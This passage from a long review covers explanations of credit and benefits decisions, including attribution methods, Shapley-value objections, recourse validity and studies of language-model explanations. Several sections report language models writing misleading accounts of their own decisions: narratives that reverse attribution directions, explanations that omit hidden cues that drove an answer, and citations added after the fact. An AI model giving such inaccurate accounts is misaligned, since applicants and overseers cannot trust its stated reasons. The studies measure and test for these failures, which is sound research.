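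Krishna and colleagues then showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations and asked which they would trust if the two conflicted. They chose KernelSHAP in two thirds of the disagreements in which it appeared. In about a third of cases people appealed to a method's theory or how recent it was, and in another third they chose the explanation that better matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition favors plausible explanations, so people could reject a faithful one because the model was doing something strange.

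Of the 14 participants who had encountered disagreements in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no method and two measured fidelity. The often quoted figure of 86% for practitioners with no principled way to resolve disagreements is the share of these 14 who were in the first two groups.

### What an attribution leaves open

Some researchers have tried to prove limits on attributions that apply however carefully a lender computes them. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) consider someone who sees a feature's attribution and wants to know how the model would respond to a small change in that feature. For example, a loan applicant might want to know whether her score would rise if she reduced her card use slightly.

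The proof requires the attribution method to meet two conditions. First, the attributions must add up to the difference between the model's output for the applicant and its average output for the reference cases. Second, if the model adds up separate effects, each feature's attribution must depend only on that feature's own effect. SHAP meets both conditions, as does Integrated Gradients, which averages the model's slope along a path from the reference to the applicant.

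The proof also assumes that the feature can vary smoothly near the applicant and that at least some reference cases lie outside the range of changes she is considering. The possible models must also be flexible enough to combine any behavior near her with different behavior farther away, as most neural networks are. Under these conditions, no rule for reading the attribution can guarantee better results than guessing.

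Card use in the invented case shows why. The applicant uses 82% of her limits, the reference uses 45%, and the attribution is −14 points. Suppose the model adds the effect of card use to the effects of her other features. Three different models could produce the same −14:

| How card use affects the score above 45% | Attribution at 82% | Effect of cutting card use to 77% |
|---|---|---|
| Falls steadily | −14 | +1.9 |
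| Falls 20 points by 70%, then recovers | −14 | −2.5 |
| Falls 14 points by 60%, then stays flat | −14 | 0 |

A lender can rule out the second model by requiring that higher card use never raise a score, the kind of constraint Nair and colleagues recommend. The applicant still could not tell the first model from the third. If she knew the model was linear, she could use the attribution and the reference value to work out the effect of any change. Bilodeau and colleagues exclude linear models from their result for this reason.

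One defense of SHAP is that a denial letter makes no claim about small changes. In all three models, the applicant would gain 14 points by cutting her card use to 45%, so the attribution correctly describes the difference between her and the reference. This defense works for a lender whose notice explains only that difference, but it doesn't help an applicant who treats the letter as advice and pays off part of a balance.

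The theorem covers the worst case, but SHAP and Integrated Gradients also did little better than guessing in almost every experiment Bilodeau and colleagues ran on trained models. The researchers trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular datasets, one of them on credit approvals, and changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. The methods had to predict whether the change would affect the model's output, or in which direction. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better.

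The FinRegLab results, in which SHAP beat LIME on complex models, seem to contradict this because the two teams tested different things. Blattner and colleagues asked whether four named features mattered more than four others. A list can pass that test even if nobody can use it to predict the effect of a small change in one feature.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* recommends defining the question and running the model many times to answer it. In one example, about 20,000 runs could show whether a 5% change in any of ten features moves the output by more than 1%. The test would raise no false alarms and detect over 90% of real effects, provided there is a known limit on how much the output can change for a given change in the features. A lender can easily run this test, but an applicant who has only the lender's letter can't, because it requires access to the model.

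*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single features can fail even for very simple functions that involve just one group of correlated features. It also proves a positive result for attributions to whole groups, which supports merging related features into factors.

### When exact Shapley values name an irrelevant fact

Huang and Marques-Silva make a different objection, about the decision itself rather than the effect of a later change. They argue that a measure of importance should give irrelevant features a score of zero and relevant features a nonzero score. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient reason, which is a minimal set of feature values that guarantees the decision whatever values the other features take.

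*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that, for some models and inputs, exact Shapley values give an irrelevant feature a nonzero value and a relevant one zero. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no functions with any number of variables. Better software cannot fix this problem because the values are already exact.

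A simple lending rule shows how this can affect a notice. A lender denies anyone with a past bankruptcy, and anyone who has both high card use and a short credit history. One applicant has a bankruptcy, high card use and a long history. Her bankruptcy guarantees the denial, and her card use is irrelevant because the rule counts it only when the history is short. The example assumes that half the population has each trait, independently of the others, and that the software averages over that population.

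| Fact about the applicant | Part of a sufficient reason? | Shapley value for denial |
|---|---|---|
| Past bankruptcy | Yes | +0.42 |
| High card use | No | +0.04 |
| Long credit history | No | −0.08 |

A notice that gives two reasons would list her card use, even though it had no effect on her denial. The rule is reasonable by credit standards because no adverse fact ever helps an applicant. The error can therefore occur even when the direction of each feature's effect is constrained.

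Baseline Shapley prevents it only with some reference profiles. If the reference applicant has none of the three problems, card use correctly gets zero. The lender would also have approved a reference applicant with a short credit history but low card use. With that reference, however, card use gets +0.33, because the software combines the applicant's card use with the reference applicant's short history.

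One defense of Shapley values is that they measure something different from relevance, so the two need not match. The value of 0.04 reflects the fact that high card use raises the average chance of denial in this population. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) rejects this defense because a feature can have the largest Shapley value even if it plays no part in any explanation and changing it would not help anyone flip the decision. The defense works if the lender wants to explain why the applicant looks riskier than average, but not if the notice must state why she was denied, as Regulation B requires.

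The objection applies only to the final approve-or-deny output, but many lenders explain a score, to which card use might contribute in every case. The objection also proves only that failures exist. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* leaves the question of how common they are to later research.

Later work in the same line keeps Shapley's formula but changes the value it divides among the features. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) traces the failures to the characteristic function, the rule that assigns a value to each set of known features. *The Explanation Game* (2025) replaces the usual average with a function inspired by game theory, and *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) requires any replacement to give a score of zero to every irrelevant feature and to no others. In the lending example, a suitable function would give a set of facts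 the value 1 if those facts guarantee denial and 0 if they don't. The bankruptcy would then receive all the credit. Checking for guarantees is easy with three facts but much harder with 652 features.

Researchers can measure how often such errors occur by planting a known rule in a system and checking whether a tool recovers it. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) did this in 86 cases with language models that return probabilities for fixed options. When either of two triggers was enough, KernelSHAP recovered the pair in 57% to 82% of cases using probabilities and in 89% to 100% using log-odds. One trigger already pushes the probability close to 1, so the second adds little to it, whereas log-odds have no upper limit. The rates may not apply to lending because these were text models, but credit rules can have the same structure, such as a penalty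 triggered by either a bankruptcy or a past-due account.

### Models that people can read directly

One response to these problems is to avoid explaining complex models afterward. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued for this in a 2019 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. The argument is that any explanation short enough to read must differ from a complex model somewhere, and its reader can't tell where. A model simple enough to read is its own explanation. By this argument, a lender should use a simple model unless a complex one predicts much better.

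Zest AI sells machine-learning credit models and took part in the FinRegLab study. Its reply, *Model Explainability* (2025), argues that even a simple credit model has a few dozen features, many of them ratios, and that nobody can see from the formula which ones decided a case. For example, a feature with a large weight may hardly vary between applicants. Lenders therefore already use software to compute reasons from simple models, and Zest AI sees no reason to treat complex ones differently.

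The point about software is correct, and even a scorecard needs a reference profile. But with a readable model that has no interactions, the lender does not have to choose how to divide joint effects, which is where Shapley values, single corrections and sufficient reasons differ.

Zest AI also calls Shapley's mathematics "the only defensible way" to explain such models and stresses that its own methods do not rely on approximation. This distinguishes them from LIME but does not answer the objection from Huang and Marques-Silva, whose examples use exact Shapley values.

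The FinRegLab study only partly supports the claim the company cites it to prove, that the best Shapley-based tool did equally well on simple and complex models and that no other tool did better. The claim holds for the nearest-neighbor test, where the best result was 3% of neighbors approved for both kinds of model. On the perturbation test, the best SHAP tool lowered the risk by 17 points for logistic regression but by only 5 for the complex models, and the best LIME tool lowered it by 19 for logistic regression.

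Zest AI also ran its own check on one of its models. It replaced the values of the features behind a stated reason with those of approved borrowers and scored the applicant again. Scores improved by 15% to 53% on average, depending on the reason, and the reason fell 5 to 16 places in the ranking. This is evidence that the stated reasons affected the score. But approved borrowers usually have better values on most features, so a minor factor could pass the same test. The company reports no comparison with reasons it left off the list, which would be needed to show that the stated reasons were the principal ones.

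The strongest argument for complex models is accuracy, since a less accurate model leads to more bad loans or more refusals of people who would have repaid. Zest AI says that choosing an interpretable model almost always means giving up significant accuracy, but it provides no figures. The FinRegLab study shows a gap of 0.051 in AUC between logistic regression and XGBoost. Part of that gap may come from the data rather than the type of model, because XGBoost had 652 features and logistic regression had 44.

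Another result from the study suggests a smaller gap. Companies submitted six models, with AUCs between 0.844 and 0.871. One used only 20 features and a proprietary method designed for interpretability. The published table does not show which model this was, but its AUC must have been at least 0.844, within 0.027 of the best of the six. On the small German loan dataset, Krishna and colleagues found almost no gap. Logistic regression classified 74% of 200 test applicants correctly, compared with 75% for the best of three more complex models and 69% for the worst.

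None of these results comes from recent loans, and 200 applicants are too few to detect a small difference. The results do not show that readable models are generally much less accurate, but even a gap of 0.027 could matter to a large lender. A lender can train both kinds of model on the same features of its own applicants and measure how much accuracy it gains from the kind whose reasons are harder to verify.

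## Explanations written by language models

A language model can put another model's attributions into words, as in the OCBC system. It may also make the decision itself, or cite passages of law or policy to support an answer. What counts as a faithful explanation depends on which of these it is doing.

| Task | What a faithful explanation must match |
|---|---|
| Putting another model's attributions into words | The attributions supplied in the prompt |
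| Explaining a decision the language model made | The facts that led it to that decision |
| Citing passages in support of an answer | The passages that the answer depended on |

Anyone who has the attributions can check a narrative against them line by line. The other two tasks provide no similar record to check an explanation against, so researchers usually have to test the language model on altered inputs.

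### Copying a list and guessing one

The simplest narration task is to repeat a ranking. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, trained a logistic regression and an XGBoost model on 39,239 loans from the online lender LendingClub. They computed attributions for 500 applicants under each model, gave the resulting feature rankings to three language models and asked them to return the rankings as lists. All but one of the 3,000 lists had the right features in the right order. The other list included "Number of Delinquencies in Past 2 Months", which should have read "Past 2 Years".

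This result is weak evidence about letters, because the outputs contained no sentences and didn't give the direction of each feature's effect, and ordinary software can copy a list without errors. In a second test, the language models saw each applicant's data and predicted risk but not the attributions, and had to name the four most important of 24 features. They named between 0.3 and 0.9 of these four features correctly on average, while a random choice would average about 0.7. Two worked examples raised the best average to about two features. A language model without the attributions can write a sensible reason for a denial, but that reason is a guess at what the credit model did.

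### A narrative that reversed the attributions

Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, trained a credit model on a public dataset of 32,581 loan applications and explained its predictions with SHAP and LIME. They rescaled and averaged the two sets of attributions, then gave the top four factors to Phi-2, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, to explain in prose. The prompt included the direction and size of each factor's effect, the predicted risk and the applicant's full profile.

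The attributions were unreliable before the language model received them. Across the dataset, SHAP and LIME shared 8 of their 10 most important features but did not agree well on the order. Kendall's tau for the eight shared features was 0.43, where 1 means identical rankings and around 0 means unrelated ones. With only eight features, that correlation is not statistically significant. LIME's top feature ranked eleventh under SHAP. When two rankings differ this much, the top four features after averaging depend partly on how the analyst rescaled the scores. The language model received only those four, which carried 72% of an applicant's total attribution on average.

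The applicant in the audited case was 34, rented a home, earned $92,000 and wanted to borrow $92,000 for a business venture. The credit model put the chance of default at 94%.

| Factor | Effect according to the attributions | Effect according to the narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | Raises risk (+0.330) | Not mentioned |
| Renting | Raises risk | Raises risk |
| Venture purpose | Lowers risk (−0.072) | Raises risk |
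| Income | Lowers risk (−0.057) | Raises risk |
| Age | Lowers risk (−0.009) | Raises risk |

Phi-2 reversed the direction of three of the four factors it named. It also omitted the largest factor, although a loan equal to a year's income is an obvious reason for concern. The narrative mentioned age, which was in the profile but was not one of the four factors supplied. ECOA restricts how lenders may use age, so a letter based on this narrative could suggest a violation that had not occurred.

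Pratama and Tseng think the language model's general associations about credit overrode the evidence in the prompt. This could explain the venture loan, which sounds speculative, but not the income. Most people would expect an income of $92,000 to lower risk, and the attributions showed that it did. A simpler explanation is that Phi-2 had to justify a high risk and presented whatever facts it picked as reasons for it.

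One proposal is to run three checks on every narrative before it is sent. The membership check requires the text to mention only the supplied factors. The direction check requires each factor's stated effect to match the sign of its attribution. The coverage check requires the text to include the largest factor. The example narrative fails all three. If a narrative fails, the lender can use a fixed template instead.

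Pratama and Tseng describe the checks as automatic and nearly free, which is true of membership and coverage if the text uses recognizable feature names. Checking direction is harder because software has to interpret whether a sentence presents a feature such as income as good or bad. A narrative that passes every check can still be no more accurate than the attributions.

Pratama and Tseng warn that one audited case is not enough to estimate a failure rate. The case does show that a language model can write an incorrect narrative even when it is given the correct directions and chooses its most probable word at every step.

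### Past defaults inside a loan grade

The same audit found a problem that better writing would not fix. In a logistic regression on the same data, a record of past default was among the strongest signs of risk. In the more complex model, it ranked 16th of 17 features, and the interest rate ranked 12th. Pratama and Tseng attribute this to loan grade, a rating from A to G that already reflects an applicant's credit history and the price of the loan. The complex model could estimate risk from the grade, so the facts behind the grade added little.

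A notice written from these attributions would probably leave out past defaults, even for an applicant whose defaults had led to the poor grade. It would be faithful to the model, which scored the grade, but the applicant would not learn which fact to dispute. If the lender named the grade instead, the reason would be much like "your score was too low", which Regulation B does not accept. The lender could also explain the grade by computing attributions for the process that assigned it, but this may not be possible if someone else assigned the grade.

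### Stronger models and unequal errors

In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) measured how often narratives go wrong. They used four datasets, on German borrowers, Saudi employees, Portuguese students and US law students, and chose from each 100 people for whom a model had predicted a bad outcome. Five language models received each person's three largest SHAP values, with their directions, and wrote an explanation addressed to that person.

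| Language model | Direction correct, all datasets | Direction correct, German borrowers | Order correct, all datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.6% | 98.0% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.4% | 92.7% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 89.7% | 81.0% | 80.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 76.2% | 67.8% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.2% | 60.5% | 72.5% |

The figures are for individual factors, but each letter contains several. If errors on the German data were independent, about 6% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's three-factor narratives would reverse at least one factor, compared with 78% of GPT-4o-mini's. Newer models were available when the study appeared and may do better. However, a lender that keeps customer data in-house may still prefer a small model it can run itself, and the small models in this study wrote less accurate narratives.

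In 86% of the direction errors, the language model said that a fact had contributed to the bad outcome when it had actually helped the person. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements plausible falsehoods. For example, having no checking account counted in an applicant's favor in the German credit model. GPT-4o-mini never described that fact correctly, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 usually did. The income error in the Phi-2 narrative is of the same kind.

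US lenders can partly remedy this by removing favorable factors from the list before the language model sees it, since an adverse action notice needs only the factors that counted against the applicant. They should also withhold the applicant's full profile, or the language model may add favorable facts back in.

The errors were more common for women and younger employees. In the Saudi data, one to five years of work experience always counted in an employee's favor, but GPT-4o-mini reversed this in 37 of 39 narratives. Among women, 53% had that much experience, compared with 26% of men, so the direction of the most important factor was correct for only 37% of women but 70% of men. Relabeling younger employees as older in the prompt made almost no difference, which shows that their errors also came from how the model treated work experience, not age, and that hiding age from it would not have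 helped.

Narratives written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 differed significantly between groups in content and tone, but not in accuracy. For the law school data, 38% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's narratives about non-white applicants included a sentence saying that race and gender had played no part, compared with 12% of those about white applicants. Relabeling the non-white applicants as white cut their rate to 10%. Narratives were limited to 250 words, so this sentence left less room for the explanation. Non-white applicants' narratives mentioned 15% of the features outside the top three when the prompt disclosed race and 28% when it did not.

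When protected characteristics were withheld, the two stronger models showed no significant differences between groups. Withholding them is a reasonable default for a lender, but the groups had at most 100 people each, too few to reveal modest differences.

Van den Bulck and colleagues used another language model to extract each narrative's claims before scoring them. They checked 100 extractions by hand and found 94 fully correct. A lender that automates the direction check this way can expect the checker to make some mistakes too.

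### When the language model made the decision

If the language model itself recommends a denial, there may be no separate attributions to compare its explanation with. The best-known evidence that such explanations mislead comes from hidden-cue tests, such as those in Turpin and colleagues' *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). Researchers add a cue that pushes the model toward one answer, then check whether its explanation mentions the cue. In a hypothetical lending test, half the files might contain a note that the branch manager expects a refusal. If the model denies more of those applicants but cites only their income, its explanations omit something that affected its decisions. Chen and colleagues reported similar omissions in 2025 for models that write out their reasoning before answering.

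These tests show that an explanation can omit a real influence, but they work only if the cue changes the answer. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that such cues change newer models' answers less often. A model that ignores the cue passes whether or not its explanations are faithful in ordinary cases.

Mayne and colleagues tested whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. They took pairs of records from seven datasets, including ones on heart disease, income and employee turnover. Most pairs were real records that differed in one or two features. The model under test answered a question about the first record and explained its answer. Five language models then predicted its answer for the second record, once with the explanation and once without. The score is the share of the predictors' errors that the explanation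 removes:

$$\mathrm{NSG}=\frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{with}}-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

Normalized simulatability gain (NSG) is the share of errors in predicting a model's behavior that its explanations remove. If explanations raise predictors' accuracy from 75% to 80%, they remove a fifth of the errors, so NSG is 20%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs, NSG ranged from 11% to 37%, so every model's explanations helped on average. NSG also varied by subject, from 6% on moral dilemmas to 43% on diabetes.

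Mayne and colleagues found that around nine tenths of this benefit remained when they replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The original explanations had an average NSG of 30% to 36%, depending on the model family, and the replacements scored 28% to 33%. The difference was consistent, which suggests that models have some information about their own decisions that other models lack.

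Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors were wrong after reading them. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. A benefits agency could have the same problem if its model's explanation for a denial cited a general rule that the model would not apply to a slightly different claimant.

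Hiding bias does not seem to be the usual cause of misleading explanations. On the income questions, they were more common when the two records differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in race, sex or age. Random variation also cannot explain most of the failures. For Qwen3-32B, NSG was 36%, while a predictor that always gave the model's most likely answer would have reached 78%.

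The hidden-cue tests and the prediction results are compatible because an explanation can omit one influence and still describe others well enough to be useful. For a credit notice, the misleading cases matter more than the average gain, since the duty to give accurate reasons applies to each applicant. The lender can test a stated reason by changing the fact it cites and running the language model again.

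Some developers try to tie the explanation to the decision by having the model write the explanation first. In *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making*, Cheng, Wang and Ghose (2026) trained a small language model on US mortgage applications to produce its reasoning, then an explanation, then a decision to approve or deny. In the main training stage, they rewarded the whole sequence when the decision matched the lender's. With the prompt for loan officers, the trained model was 84.5% accurate on new applications, compared with 87.5% for XGBoost and 63% for the same language model without this training.

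An explanation written before the decision can influence it, but may not. Cheng and colleagues evaluated the explanations mainly through human ratings. Three loan professionals preferred them to the untrained model's in 24 of 30 comparisons, and consumers preferred them in 78%. These ratings measure plausibility. To test influence directly, researchers could edit the explanation, for instance by replacing "income too low" with "income sufficient", and see whether the decision changed.

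### Citations added after the answer

A citation can be correct without being faithful. Suppose a benefits model denies a claim using an income limit it learned in training, then finds and cites the section that contains the limit. The section supports the denial, but the model did not use it to decide. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalization. They consider a citation faithful only if the document was in the model's input, supports the statement, and affected what the model wrote.

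One experiment tested for post-rationalization by having Command R+, a language model built to answer with citations, answer questions from five Wikipedia passages. The researchers then added a short phrase that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", to a different passage and asked again. A model that cites what it relied on should ignore the added phrase. Among the new answers that repeated the phrase, the model cited the altered passage 12% of the time when that passage was random, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the first answer had cited it for something else.

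Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. When asked who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model correctly named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. They then added four words from that answer to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the summary, even though the article was still available.

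This happened for 9% to 15% of cited sentences on three sets of questions about Wikipedia passages, and for 3% on a set that used other web text. The difference from 57% suggests that no single rate applies to every kind of document, but it does not show that citations have improved, since the two studies used different models and scoring.

Khan and Bhuyan also ran a control with unaltered passages. It mattered most for passages that the first answer had already cited for another sentence. After they added the words, 79% to 90% of new answers cited such a passage somewhere, but so did all of the answers in the control runs. When they counted only citations attached to the relevant sentence, the rate was 11% to 20%. Wallat and colleagues had no such control, so their 55% for the same kind of passage is hard to interpret.

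Even the controlled rates may simply reflect the model following its instruction to answer from the passages, since the changed passage does contain words from the answer. Khan and Bhuyan did not check by hand how often this explains the result.

Training a model to answer correctly did not make its citations more faithful. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other teams had built from the same model by rewarding correct final answers. None did detectably better than the original model, and one was three percentage points worse on the web text. The study would probably have detected an improvement of seven points or more.

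### Tests on legal text

Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, tested whether a model's verdict depends on the law it names. In one set of human rights cases, they asked whether the state had violated Article 8 of the European Convention, which protects private life, and then asked about Article 3, which prohibits torture, without changing the facts. They ran similar tests on US Supreme Court opinions and confidentiality agreements, with seven openly available models and usually 30 cases per model and test.

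The models named the correct authority in 67% to 100% of answers, which is not very impressive because the question usually contained the authority and the prompt told the models to name it. When the researchers switched the authority, the models changed their verdicts much less reliably, in 30% to 77% of the human rights and Supreme Court cases and 43% to 50% of the contract cases. A model with 70 billion parameters changed its verdict most often on the Supreme Court cases but at an ordinary rate on the human rights cases.

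An unchanged verdict can be correct, since a state may have violated neither article. Cases where the right answers differ are more informative. The contract test had 12 such cases for each model, and the verdict changed in 50% to 67% of them. In the rest, at least one of the two verdicts must have been wrong. The model may have ignored the clause or misunderstood it. The models' overall accuracy on these contracts was only 58% to 77%, so misunderstanding could explain many of the failures.

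On the human rights cases, changing the article altered 31% to 59% of verdicts, but rewording the question without changing its meaning also altered 14% to 23%. Some of the apparent sensitivity to the law is sensitivity to wording, so a changed verdict does not prove that the model read the article carefully.

Sadhu and colleagues replaced the name of a precedent in US court opinions with "Doe v. Roe" and left the rest of the text unchanged. The models' choice of legal holding changed in at most 22% of cases. The surrounding text often contained enough information to identify the correct holding, so this result shows only that the models could usually make the same choice without the name.

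Requiring a citation may encourage false precision. *Knowing the Form, Not the Function* (2026) describes a test on Taiwanese law in which models could omit the exact article number if they were unsure. For three of the four models, the share of answers citing an exact article fell to about 5%. Most of their other answers referred to the law only vaguely, such as "under the Civil Code". The fourth model still cited exact articles in at least half of its answers.

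Supplying the statute helps a model cite the right sections. In *GRACE* (2026), a study of Canadian law, a four-billion-parameter model cited 78% of the relevant sections with the text and 17% without it. These figures measure whether the citations were correct, not whether the answers depended on them.

A benefits agency could test that dependence by editing the legal text it gives the model. Suppose a claimant has a monthly income of $2,300 and the limit is $2,000. The model denies the claim and cites the section that contains the limit. The agency can raise the limit to $2,500 in the supplied text and run the case again. If the model still denies the claim for excess income and cites the same section, it did not apply the limit in the supplied text. If the model approves the claim, the agency has some evidence that the citation was faithful in that case, and it can repeat the test with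 other claimants and clauses.

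## When a correct reason with the right citation does not help

A person can receive a true reason with the right citation, act on it and still be refused. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) gives a constructed case from US public housing. A family applies with net assets above $100,000 and also owns a home it could live in. Either fact alone bars it from public housing. Given the rules and the application, the language model Gemma-4-12B correctly explained that the family's assets exceed the limit and cited the right clause, 24 CFR 5.618(a)(1)(i). But if the family brings its assets under the limit and reapplies, the housing authority will refuse it again because of the home.

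eCFR's *Restriction on assistance to families based on assets* lists the two bars in adjacent paragraphs joined by "or". The actual rule is also more lenient than the study's simplified version. For example, the home does not count if the family is offering it for sale, so a family that knew about the second bar might only have to put the home on the market.

### Why one true reason can fail

The family's assets and its home are each a sufficient reason, meaning a smallest set of facts that forces the decision by itself. An explanation has recourse validity if changing some of the facts it cites, and no others, would reverse the decision. Changing the request does not count, so advising a student who wants a particular grant to apply for a different one does not provide recourse.

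An explanation has recourse validity exactly when the changeable facts it cites include at least one fact from every sufficient reason. The proof has two steps. First, suppose the cited facts include none of the facts in one sufficient reason. That reason stays intact even if the person changes every cited fact, and by definition it still forces a denial.

Second, suppose the cited facts include at least one from every sufficient reason. Then the remaining facts, which stay fixed, contain no complete sufficient reason. If they forced a denial, dropping the unneeded ones would leave a minimal set that still forces a denial. That set would be a sufficient reason, but the fixed facts contain none. So the fixed facts do not force a denial, and some change to the cited facts leads to approval.

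In the housing case, an explanation that cites both the assets and the home passes, but one that cites only the assets fails at the first step because it omits the second sufficient reason.

A hitting set for a collection of sets shares at least one member with each of them. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, proved that the sufficient reasons for a decision and the smallest sets of facts whose change can reverse it are minimal hitting sets of each other. Arunkumar V restricts this result to facts the person may change and uses it to predict, from the rules alone, when a correct reason will not help. A single reason helps only if it shares a changeable fact with every other sufficient reason.

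An explanation can give recourse without being complete. The earlier lending rule denies anyone with a bankruptcy, and anyone with both high card use and a short credit history. If an applicant has all three, a letter that names only the bankruptcy and the high card use still gives her recourse.

The argument also applies to scores. Suppose the invented lender uses a scorecard, and each fact can take only the woman's value or the just-qualified applicant's. If she fixes everything except her three late payments, she reaches at most 610 points. If she fixes everything except her 82% card use, she reaches at most 617. Both totals are below 620, so each fact is a sufficient reason. Fixing both gives her 623. The lender's three-item letter therefore gives her recourse, but a letter with only the top reason would not. Her time in the job lowered her score by six points, but she does not need to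 change it.

### Seven rule systems and 20 language models

Arunkumar V converted seven sets of rules into small programs. Four decide whether to allow requests to computer systems, using policies written for Cedar and Gatekeeper, two tools that control what users and software may do. The other three cover food assistance (SNAP), federal student aid and public housing. Each program uses 5 to 10 facts, few enough to list every combination and compute every sufficient reason.

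| Rule system | Denials with two or more sufficient reasons | Of these, no single reason gives recourse | Of these, unchangeable facts or the request alone force denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar, document sharing | 1,900 of 4,504 | 95% | 15% |
| Cedar, GitHub example | 16 of 336 | 0% | 0% |
| Gatekeeper, allowed repositories | 192 of 448 | 100% | 0% |
| Gatekeeper, privileged containers | 56 of 276 | 100% | 0% |
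| SNAP | 2,176 of 3,108 | 95% | 45% |
| Student aid | 3,246 of 3,428 | 99.8% | 70% |
| Public housing | 2,204 of 2,292 | 100% | 86% |

The GitHub example is the exception because all its sufficient reasons include the same fact about the user's role, so changing that fact resolves them all.

The study tested language models on 420 denials. From each system, it drew 30 denials with several reasons and 30 with only one. Twenty language models wrote 141,750 explanations under various prompts. In the standard prompt, they received the rules, the request and the decision, and had to explain the denial in two to four sentences for an audit log. In a separate run, Qwen3-14B listed the facts each explanation gave as reasons, and a program computed whether changing those facts could reverse the decision.

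### Checks that missed the failure

A check is useful if it scores explanations that give recourse above those that don't. The study measured this by AUROC (the AUC of the FinRegLab experiment), on which 0.5 is chance. One check tested whether the explanation named a reason that the rules had actually triggered. Its AUROC was 0.93 for denials with a single reason, among the smaller open models, but only 0.49 for denials with several reasons, across all 20 models. Of the explanations that cited at least one sufficient reason in full, 37% would still leave the person denied after acting on them.

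Language models acting as judges were also poor at telling whether the reasons were true. Three judges rated between 84% and 89% of explanations 4 or 5 out of 5 for correctness, and these ratings had an AUROC of only 0.56 to 0.62. The judges did better when asked whether the request would succeed if the person changed exactly the facts named in the explanation. GPT-6 Luna then reached an AUROC of 0.97 and Gemma-4-31B 0.92, but Qwen3.8-27B reached only 0.67. An agency planning to use such a judge should first compare the judge's ratings with computed answers for some of the agency's own cases.

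### Which explanations gave recourse

For denials with several reasons, the smallest open models (8 to 21 billion parameters) gave recourse in 23–70% of explanations, and larger open models (27 to 32 billion) did so in 44–97%. The five frontier models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, did so in 92–99%. When four of the open models reasoned before answering, their rates rose from 40–77% to 89–99%. Every group did worse as the number of sufficient reasons grew.

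| Sufficient reasons | Small open models | Small open models asked for every rule | Four open models with reasoning | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 59% | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| 3 | 33% | 71% | 92% | 98% |
| 4 or more | 12% | 43% | 76% | 84% |

The last row is based on only 34 cases. In those cases, the smallest change that would reverse the decision involved 4.5 facts on average, so an explanation that gives only one or two facts is unlikely to include all the facts that would have to change.

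The simplest remedy was to add a sentence to the prompt asking for every rule that caused the denial. This improved all 14 open models that had started below 90%, by 14 to 61 percentage points. Frontier models gained at most 5 points because they had little room to improve. Asking three small models what the person would need to change made almost no difference, but giving them the full list of computed reasons raised their average to 95%.

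The language model also needs access to the rules. Without them, Gemma-4-31B's score fell from 97% to 58% overall, and from 100% to 15% on public housing. An agency would face this problem if it asked a language model to explain decisions from a system whose rules the model could not access.

### Whether the advice works as written

Recourse validity requires only that some change to the cited facts would work, so an explanation can pass without describing that change. Arunkumar V therefore extracted the specific changes that explanations proposed and ran the decision again. When three small models were asked what the person should change, 25% to 34% of their explanations had recourse validity, but only 17% to 21% gave advice that worked as written. The advice worked in 59% to 64% of the explanations with recourse validity and in at most 2% of the others.

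Thirteen models also wrote explanations for the person who made the request. The advice in these explanations worked as written in 8% to 56% of cases, although the models' recourse validity was 37% to 95%. Recourse validity is therefore best read as an optimistic estimate of how often an explanation leads to a working change.

*On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) proposes a stricter kind of explanation that lists the facts to change, their new values, and the facts that must stay as they are. Meeting these conditions guarantees the new decision, whatever else changes. The housing family's letter would list bringing its assets under the limit, selling the home and keeping its income within the income limit, along with anything else that must not change.

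The study's percentages do not estimate how often real applicants face this problem. It counts every combination of facts equally, and real applicants are probably less likely than random combinations to have several disqualifying facts at once. The rules are also simplified, with the SNAP version covering only one-person households, and some of the regulations it copies have not been updated to match newer statutes. The results also depend on how the study defines the request. In the privileged-containers rules, any single reason gives recourse if the person may turn a new request into an update, and no single reason does otherwise.

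Extraction by a language model adds some error, especially since Qwen3-14B also read its own explanations. A hand check of 200 explanations gave the same verdict on recourse for 95% of them. Nobody hand-checked the extraction of proposed changes, so the figures for advice as written are less secure. The hitting-set result doesn't depend on extraction, because it follows from the rules.

### What a short list of reasons assumes

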